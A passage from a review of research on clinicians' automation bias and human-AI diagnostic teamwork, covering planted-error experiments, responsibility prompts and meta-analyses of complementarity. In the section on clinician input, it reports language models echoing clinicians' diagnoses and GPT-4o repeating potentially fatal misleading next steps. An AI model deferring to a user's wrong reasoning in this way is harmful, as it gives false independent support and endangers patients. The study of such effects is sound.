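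Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, tested systematically biased models, whose errors followed a pattern instead of falling at random. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the models' predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points. The drop among Dratsch's radiologists was much larger, but it is the difference between right and wrong advice on single images, whereas Jabbour's figure is a change in overall accuracy from a baseline.

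These experiments all tested wrong statements, but software can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The typical reader's miss rate roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%, much as it did with the robot and the circuit boards. Because the same readers worked under both conditions, the 32-point drop means that the prompts made their performance worse, rather than merely failing to improve it. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

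### How much experience protects

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still rated fewer than half of the wrongly advised mammograms correctly. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between experience levels in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real children's records for signs of autism. For two of the records, they had software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time and those who had finished training 67%.

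The 0% is weak evidence because the published percentages work out to only ten decisions with wrong software, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians were also less accurate when the software was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which is hard to explain except by chance or the difficulty of particular cases. The clinicians' confidence may matter more for supervision. It was high whether the software was right or wrong, so the trainees had little reason to ask a senior colleague for help.

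*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. AI feedback generally improved accuracy, but it did not help either group when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students with images that showed an abnormality, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

Experience probably protects clinicians by giving them something to check the advice against. A radiologist who has seen thousands of mammograms forms a firm impression of the image before weighing the software's rating, while a novice forms a weak one that the rating easily displaces. This would also explain why general training in AI did not protect Qazi's physicians from wrong advice. A physician can know that a language model makes mistakes and still be unable to tell which of six recommendations is wrong.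 But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

### Clinicians who doubt the advice

Clinicians don't always follow a system so readily. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. They relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgment in both cases. This summary comes from *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), which also reports a pilot study with very different results.

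In one experiment, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation and accepted or rejected it. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. They also rated their trust in each recommendation on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was correct. They rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower, so they had, on average, some sense that the wrong advice was worse, even though they often accepted it.

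Feedback doesn't seem to have helped much. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. The first four recommendations were correct. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Over the whole session, they accepted wrong advice slightly more than 41% of the time, even though by the end they had seen the AI fail in about half the cases. The cases differed, so this doesn't prove that feedback was useless, but one would expect participants who were learning to be wary to accept wrong advice less often as the session went on.

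Küper's participants were dermatologists judging images from their own field, so they could fall back on a confident reading of their own. Choudhury's were mostly nurses assessing diagnoses, and the researchers did not intend to test how well they could do this on their own. The researchers recruited them through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. For a nurse who doubts a recommendation but has no alternative diagnosis, accepting it may be the better of two poor options. In practice, a nurse could also ask someone.

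These results would be consistent with each other if clinicians' decisions to follow advice depend mainly on how easily they can check it, not on how much they say they trust it. If so, a hospital can't rely on a survey of staff attitudes to find out whether clinicians are following bad advice. Relying too little on advice can also be harmful. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%. Whatever the reason, those physicians left a lot of good advice unused.

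### Whether explanations help

The experiments give little evidence that clinicians spot bad advice more easily when software shows the basis for it, although designers often add explanations for that purpose. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Jabbour's biased models lowered accuracy by over 11 points without explanations and by about 9 with them, only a slight improvement. With a standard model, predictions with explanations raised accuracy by over 4 points. In Morey's study, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo told Ohio State University overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Annotations shown without a prediction influenced the nurses in the same directions, helpful and harmful, but less strongly.

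*A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, an older experiment, also found that explanations did not significantly change how often technicians who classify stages of sleep detected the software's wrong classifications. Only nine technicians took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Many explanations are approximations, often produced afterwards by a second program, rather than records of how the software reached its answer. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows the clinician where the software found something, which is useful if nothing is there but much less useful if the software has highlighted the right place and misread it.

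A warning about a specific recommendation may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with a design similar to Qazi's, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and the light were based on the average judgment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

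The traffic light is a second check by other software. Planted errors are a favourable test of it, because the other models have no particular tendency to make a mistake that a researcher inserted by hand. The evidence on overlapping errors suggests that language models often share their natural mistakes. When they do, the light could turn green for a wrong answer, giving the physician two misleading signals instead of one. The group also received both cues, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped.

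### Automation bias or ordinary false information

Qazi and colleagues attribute their physicians' lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result shows the ordinary effect of false information, not a bias specific to automation. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a colleague, or reads it in a referral letter, may make much the same mistake. Both groups in Qazi's trial received advice from ChatGPT, and only the correctness of that advice differed, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

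A better-designed trial would add a group that received identical wrong recommendations attributed to a human expert with the same stated accuracy. If that group's scores fell just as far, the loss would not be specific to automation. The researchers would also need to attribute the correct recommendations to the expert, because physicians might accept more advice, right or wrong, from one source than from the other. Automation would be the problem only if the gap between physicians' scores with correct and wrong advice was wider when they thought the advice came from software. The researchers would need another group that received no advice to measure the harm.

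Sánchez describes an experiment that made part of this comparison by giving physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This is good evidence for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's position, at least for advice that a physician reads once in an experiment. But changing the attribution doesn't reproduce every difference between software and a colleague. A system gives advice on every case, in the same place on the screen, and after several months a clinician may treat that advice differently from a colleague's occasional opinion.

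The disagreement is also partly about what "automation bias" means. If it means giving a system's output too much weight, physicians can show it even if they overtrust their colleagues just as much. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies most strongly to a narrower meaning, in which people trust a machine more than a person who said the same thing.

Even on the broader meaning, a fall in scores does not prove bias. The physicians in Qazi's study had reasons to expect good advice from ChatGPT and couldn't know that the researchers had altered half of one group's recommendations, so deferring to it may have been sensible. To prove bias, the researchers would have to show that physicians followed a recommendation even though the case notes contained enough evidence against it to outweigh the model's apparent track record. Morey's easy cases come closer to showing this, because nurses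 who saw the same data without a prediction judged those patients correctly.

Which remedies are worth trying in a hospital depends on whether clinicians respond to bad advice from software much as they respond to bad advice from colleagues. If they do, habits that guard against any bad advice, such as reaching a diagnosis before hearing someone else's, will probably help more than lessons about the peculiarities of AI. If the effect depends on automation, changing how the software presents its advice is more promising.

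### How far the results apply to practice

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than clinicians would tolerate from a real product.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What the main result compares wrong advice with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 correct | Correct advice |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 (43%) | The participant's own first judgment |
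| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%) | Correct advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 (52%) | Correct advice |

Experiments in which the advice is often wrong exaggerate the total loss of accuracy. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were about 60 points less accurate on mammograms that came with wrong advice. With 30% of the advice wrong, that lowers accuracy over the whole set by 18 points. With 3% wrong, the same drop would lower it by 1.8 points, and the correct advice could easily raise it by more.

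These experiments probably overstate the harm per patient but understate the chance that a clinician will accept any given error. Someone who has just seen a system fail several times has reason to be suspicious, and Rainey's participants did report less trust at the end of the study than at the beginning. A clinician who has seen 300 correct recommendations in a row has no such reason, and may be more likely to accept the next one if it is wrong. None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure the complacency that might build up over months.

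These experiments probably overstate the effect of wrong advice because there is no patient. A physician on a ward who doubts a recommendation can ask another question, repeat the examination, order a test or wait a day, while a participant has only the written case and the advice. Participants also face few consequences for accepting a wrong answer, and they may assume that researchers would only supply advice worth following.

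Time pressure works in the opposite direction. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors get, and people tend to rely on automation more when they are rushed. In Choudhury's study, the half of the participants who had 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of the wrong advice, and the half who had no limit accepted 49.5%. But the two halves also read different cases, so a difference in difficulty could be hiding a real effect of time pressure.

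Simulated systems could make wrong advice look more or less harmful than it is. Real software makes many of its mistakes on cases that are hard for everyone, where bad advice can do less harm because the clinician might have been wrong anyway. Researchers can plant errors on cases that clinicians would otherwise get right, which makes the advice look more harmful. But planted errors may also be cruder than natural ones, and so easier to catch. Rainey and colleagues avoided this problem by using the natural errors of a real model, which had performed well on its laboratory test images but got only 12 of 21 hospital examinations right. Its feedback still gave the radiographers no benefit on the examinations it got wrong.

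## Experiments that change how the work is divided

Some researchers change how clinicians and automated systems divide the work. They vary who answers first, who is responsible for the answer, or what happens when the clinician and the system disagree. Experiments with planted errors keep this division fixed and vary the advice instead.

### Who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders in which physicians and an AI system can work on a case. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who each had an hour for up to six written cases. The system, a customised version of GPT-4, produced its own diagnoses and next steps, and could compare them with the physician's and criticise both. In one group (27 physicians, 108 cases), physicians saw the system's analysis before answering,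 much as in simultaneous reading. The other group (43 physicians, 146 cases) used sequential reading. These physicians first answered with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answer into the system, and finally kept or revised their answer.

Physicians averaged 85% when the system went first and 82% when the physicians went first. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the system went first (1.1 to 16), but this was a secondary comparison. The system alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%, so neither order achieved complementarity.

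The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the system's analysis and about 7 points higher afterward. Some of that gain may come from looking at the case a second time. A group that revised its answers without any advice would have shown how much. After revision, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 raised scores by only 2 points. Everett and colleagues credit the larger gain to their collaborative design, which is plausible, but the two trials recruited different physicians. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Randomly assigning physicians to the ordinary and customised versions would be a fairer test.

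### When the clinician's answer influences the system

Sequential reading keeps the clinician's first judgment independent of the system, but in this trial that judgment then influenced the system's analysis. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. They later checked 58 of its analyses against physicians' initial answers. When GPT-4 had been given the physician's answer, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not.

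If the system would have repeated the diagnosis whatever the case notes contained, its agreement is no evidence that the diagnosis is right, even though such a list looks like independent support to the physician reading it. The system also becomes less likely to catch what the physician missed, and catching those misses is the main reason for having a second checker.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinical reasoning affects the output of eight language models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published case records. The study used prepared reasoning rather than live conversations with clinicians. Expert reasoning that included the correct diagnosis made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list it, though part of that gain came from models repeating the diagnosis they had been given. Reasoning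 that omitted the correct diagnosis made them 5.4 points less likely to list it, on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

A hospital can prevent this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, which takes none of the clinician's time. But the software would then lack whatever the clinician had correctly worked out, so it should probably answer twice, once without the clinician's reasoning and once with it, and show both answers. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in three newer models and preserved the benefit of expert reasoning.

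### A copilot during the consultation

In a live consultation, clinicians also influence the software through the questions they ask patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. In the other 120, physicians worked without the assistant or any reference sources. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

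Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of assisted consultations and 47.8% of unassisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Assisted consultations took 10.7% longer on average (364 seconds compared with 329). The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary practice, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the unassisted physicians couldn't look anything up.

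The assistant also ran in the background during the unassisted consultations with its suggestions hidden, which let the researchers measure how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it. When the assistant displayed a wrong suggestion, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), so over-reliance probably doesn't explain all 29 matches in the assisted consultations. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal.

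A 40% match without any influence from the screen suggests that physicians and software make many of the same errors. Some cases probably mislead both. The assistant also heard only the conversation the physician led, so a physician who asked mostly about the heart would have given it mostly evidence about the heart.

The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points. On the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 7.7 points. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted physicians had done, so some cases counted as hard only because those physicians were unlucky, and others counted as easy only because they were lucky. This makes the assistant look more helpful than it was on the hard cases and less helpful than it was on the easy ones.

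### Who is responsible for the answer

Diffusion of responsibility is most likely when nobody can trace a result to one person. Cymek and colleagues, who ran the circuit-board experiment, expect people to put in less effort alongside a robot when the two share a goal and nobody can credit the outcome to either one. Pairs of people have the same problem. In two aviation studies that Cymek and colleagues cite, two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a clinic, the outcome is easier to trace because the clinician usually signs the decision.

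Clinicians may check software at least as much as they check a colleague. In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning an incorrect first opinion when it came from the AI rather than from another radiologist. The readers may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to see.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, directly varied how responsibility was allocated. Ninety-six licensed hospital physicians, 24 in each of four groups, diagnosed 10 cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and its reasons. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician moved on to the next case. Otherwise, the physician could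 revise their diagnosis and then rated their confidence again.

One group read a statement that gave physicians full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. Prompts during the cases reinforced these statements. In a third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received advice but no statements or prompts about responsibility.

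| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Reported calibration score | Average confidence implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 | 74% |
| Full physician responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 | 79% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 | 88% |
| Prompts at disagreements | 71.7% | 0.040 | 76% |

Accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher among physicians who received prompts at disagreements than in the control group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference. Equal responsibility lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, but the confidence interval (−19.9 to 0.7) includes zero.

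The calibration score measures how well confidence matched accuracy, and lower is better. Liu and Wu converted each confidence rating from a 1–7 scale to a 0–1 scale, scored each diagnosis 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and defined calibration as the absolute difference between the two. The reported scores are too low for a difference taken case by case. A physician who is 80% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time would be off by 0.2 on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, an average of 0.44. Subtracting average accuracy from average confidence gives only 0.20, which is much closer to the scores in the table.

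If Liu and Wu did subtract the averages, a good score shows only that physicians' average confidence was close to their average accuracy. Someone who was 72% confident in every answer and right 72% of the time would score a perfect zero without any idea which answers were wrong. The last column of the table assumes that Liu and Wu used this method and that physicians were overconfident. On those assumptions, the prompts at disagreements improved calibration almost entirely by raising accuracy, since confidence was about the same as in the control group. The equal-responsibility group was less accurate and more confident, which would make it harder for physicians to judge when to ask for help.

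Physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI and those who were prompted when they disagreed with it both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, at rates that did not differ significantly from each other. Yet the equal-responsibility group had the lowest accuracy and the prompted group had the highest. The prompts may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad, but the published outcomes don't separate useful revisions from harmful ones. The equal-responsibility group's low score is also puzzling because GPT-5.2 probably answers most licensing-exam cases correctly, so physicians who followed it more often should have scored higher.

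Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Liu and Wu wrote down their outcomes and analyses before collecting data but registered the study as a trial only afterwards. They describe simple randomisation, which would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the recruitment platform may have balanced the groups. The physicians also knew that their decisions could not harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

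The larger problem is that Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The successful prompts appeared when a second look was most useful, so they may have worked as reminders to check. Showing another group a neutral message, such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Please review the case", would have tested this. If that group had done as well, a hospital could use the reminder without changing anyone's responsibility.

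Prompts that appear when the physician and the AI disagree also can't help when both make the same mistake. In this experiment, a physician who made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI went straight to the next case.

### Ways to keep clinicians checking

A clinician who records a judgment before seeing the system's advice has something to compare the advice with. Writing the judgment down also takes some thought. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 clinicians who were observed using language models. They mostly looked things up, scanning the output for one confirming detail, but they engaged more deeply when the model played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note.

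The trial by Everett and colleagues is the best clinical test here of having physicians record a judgment before they see the system's. It found no gain in accuracy over letting the system go first. Physicians who answered first spent 688 seconds per case and the others 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, about 15% more time per case. Pooled comparisons of simultaneous and sequential reading cover many more studies than this one trial.

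Clinicians can also become attached to what they wrote. Interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* found that clinicians tended to anchor on their initial, unassisted list of diagnoses, and the researchers suspect that the two-stage design made this worse. First judgments are still useful as a record. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) used them to count how often physicians kept correct answers and how often they kept wrong ones.

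A forced pause, a checklist or a diagnostic time-out interrupts a clinician's quick, automatic judgment and gives them a chance to reason more slowly. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls these cognitive forcing functions and cites clinical studies in which they improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias did. Liu and Wu's experiment, which used prompts at disagreements, comes close to a clinical test of this idea with AI advice, although the software did not impose a fixed delay.

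Liu and Wu did not include time among their outcomes, but the time a fixed pause would add is easy to estimate. With the hypothetical screening software that raises 105 flags per 1,000 women, a 30-second pause at every flag would take the clinician 53 minutes. Pausing at all 1,000 cases would take more than eight hours, but it would also cover cancers that the software failed to flag.

**Displayed uncertainty.** A warning that a particular answer may be wrong helps clinicians decide where to spend effort. The best clinical experiment on this is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which physicians who saw accuracy ratings and traffic lights scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. According to its registry entry, three language models would rate their confidence in each recommendation. The light would be red if the average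 rating fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions, green only if the average reached 100%, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would produce a red light because they average about 88%.

Such a strict rule should make green lights rare, which limits false reassurance, but frequent red lights could cause alert fatigue. One of the planned raters, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same family as the ChatGPT-5.1 model that physicians consulted, so the rating was not fully independent of the advice.

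The registry entry lists a planned session of about 75 minutes for six cases in both groups, so physicians had roughly 12.5 minutes per case, including any time spent on the cues. Clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues disliked probabilistic language, so a colour might suit clinicians on a busy ward better than a percentage.

**Seeded test errors.** Researchers plant errors in advice to measure how well clinicians check it. A hospital could do the same in routine work to keep clinicians checking. They would know that some cases were tests, which would give them another reason to stay alert when real errors are rare. Each clinician would learn afterwards which errors they had missed, and individual feedback of this kind reduced loafing in the monitoring experiments.

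The evidence from clinicians is less encouraging. Feedback after every case was of little help to the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study, perhaps because many of them lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. Seeding can motivate clinicians to look for errors, but it can't give them that knowledge.

Seeding also takes time. At 11 minutes a case, roughly the pace in the trial by Everett and colleagues, 20 test cases would occupy a clinician for almost four hours. Even then, a clinician who caught 16 of the 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. Pooling results across a department would give a more precise estimate, but no individual feedback. Either way, the hospital would have to use archived cases or correct each planted error before it could affect a patient's care.

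Training clinicians to understand how a system fails should help them notice when it does. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. At the trial's pace, a physician could work through 96 cases in 20 hours, so a hospital might do better to spend some of the training time on practice cases where the system is wrong.

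Prompting clinicians when they disagree with the software looks like the best candidate for a larger trial. It produced the biggest gain and interrupts clinicians only when there is something to resolve. The prompts don't appear when the clinician and the software make the same error, so a hospital could also seed a few cases in which the software agrees with a common clinical mistake.

### From one session to months of use

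Random assignment lets these researchers attribute a difference in accuracy to the arrangement they changed, but an arrangement often has several parts. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first also automatically saw a comparison of their reasoning with the system's, while the others could choose whether to see it. The trial therefore compares two complete workflows and can't isolate the effect of answering first.

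The experiments are also short. Liu and Wu's physicians saw at most 10 disagreements, whereas a clinician who handles 30 cases a day and disagrees with the AI on a fifth of them would see 120 prompts in 20 working days. Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue could weaken the effect over time. A clinician might learn to dismiss the prompt without reading it, or to avoid it by agreeing with the AI more often.

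Cusacovich and colleagues checked whether the benefit of their assistant changed as physicians worked through their cases, but even 20 consultations give little indication of a trend. The benefit appeared to be larger later in the sequence and smaller after a heavy recent workload. Both patterns could be due to chance, and neither would reveal deskilling.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on repeated use. For clinical software, researchers could randomly assign departments to different ways of dividing the work for six months and test the same clinicians at the start and end. Some test cases should come with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. Catching fewer wrong recommendations at the end would suggest growing complacency, and scoring lower on the cases without advice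 would suggest deskilling. They would also need a comparison group without the software, because clinicians' skills can change over six months for other reasons.

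## Pooled comparisons of clinician, system and pair

One experiment tests one system on one set of cases, but a meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments, so it can show whether joint supervision usually helps. The answer depends on whether the pair is compared with the clinician alone or with whichever of the clinician and the system performs better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. The advice helped people, but they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the same experiment, people also classified photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI advice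 90%. This is an example of complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone.

A hospital that will keep a clinician on every case mainly needs to know whether the pair performs better than the clinician alone. If a hospital is considering letting the software act alone, it needs to know whether adding a clinician improves on the software's performance.

### Results from 106 experiments

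Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results measured on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

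Chance can slightly inflate the score of whichever partner appears better, the person or the system. Suppose both are truly right 80% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 81.7%, so a pair that is also truly right 80% of the time will, on average, seem worse than the better partner.

Chance can't explain the main pattern in the data, though, because it would make the pair look worse whether the person or the AI was better. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the weaker partner usually decided when the AI was better.

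Pairs were less accurate than the better partner alone when they chose between fixed options (−0.27), as in many diagnostic tasks. They did slightly better than that partner when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and argue that most participants never had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case.

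| Results from the re-analysis | Pair compared with the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may mainly help people who can find out which ones came with correct answers. But the last row is based on only 24 results, and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Clinicians also rarely get such prompt feedback in practice, and it seems to have helped those in Choudhury's experiment only a little.

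### Pooled clinical studies

The clinical evidence looks broadly similar. According to the abstract that Fitton reproduced, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a reliability analysis on data from 52 clinical studies. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component or whole system does its job, so it can be measured for a clinician, a piece of software or a team. The researchers found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely reach full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and simultaneous reading helped more than sequential reading.

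Clinicians who see the software's output straight away may benefit more, even if they check it no better, because they adopt it more often, which raises accuracy whenever the software is more accurate than they are. In the earlier worked example of advice, increasing the clinician's acceptance of all conflicting advice from 50% to 80% improves the pair's accuracy from 82.8% to 84.5%, but it also raises the share of cases in which advice misleads the clinician from 3.2% to 5.1%. Junior clinicians may also benefit more without checking better, because they have more errors to correct. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the inexperienced radiologists also did worst when the advice was wrong.

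In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. Two measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. On average, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74. This estimate is almost uninformative, because clinicians who are right half the time can at most double their accuracy.

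Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. So even if the average gain is real, a hospital can infer little from it about how its own system will perform. Three studies that measured time found almost no difference on average.

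Language models improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. A more complete, better organised note can still give the wrong dose, so a quality score can't replace an error count. Checking drafts also takes time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited a model's drafts finished each summary about a minute sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer over referrals.

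Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mapped a wider set of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. They classed the findings of 121 studies (86%) as positive. They warn against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness, since "positive" could mean higher accuracy, faster work or just that users accepted the system.

Many of these studies could not have shown whether complementarity existed. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Only 4 of the 26 studies of treatment decisions defined effectiveness by patient outcomes. Fifty-seven studies measured trust, but only 6 checked whether it matched the system's accuracy or a similar standard. Strong and colleagues found no systematic prospective evaluation of deskilling. They also note that measures of speed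 can miss the work of verifying outputs, settling disagreements and documenting decisions.

### What an average hides

Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in how pairs compared with the better partner reflects real differences between results rather than chance. The pair scored 4 points below the better partner on the hotel task and 9 points above it on the bird task, so the average gain of 2.5 points describes neither result. Amoei and colleagues treat complementarity as a claim about a particular task, mix of cases, model version and workflow.

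Some arrangements hardly appear in the pooled data. Only three of Vaccaro's 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) tests a theory of complementarity on seven clinical case studies, all of which used sequential reading. In one, 21 medical professionals classified 20 heart tracings with help from a simulated AI. These studies provide little evidence about software that sorts a queue, or acts by itself while a clinician monitors it.

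Publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish favourable results, could also distort the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it, and argue that it would have favoured gains from combining people and AI, whereas they found a loss relative to the better of the two alone. That argument doesn't apply to the comparison with people alone, where they found a gain of 0.64. Including any unpublished studies in which AI didn't help would shrink that gain.

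The analysis also included only studies of tasks that the AI and the person could each do alone. That leaves out work that needs both of them, as when software relies on data from a clinician's physical examination.

### Whether a supervising physician lowers accuracy

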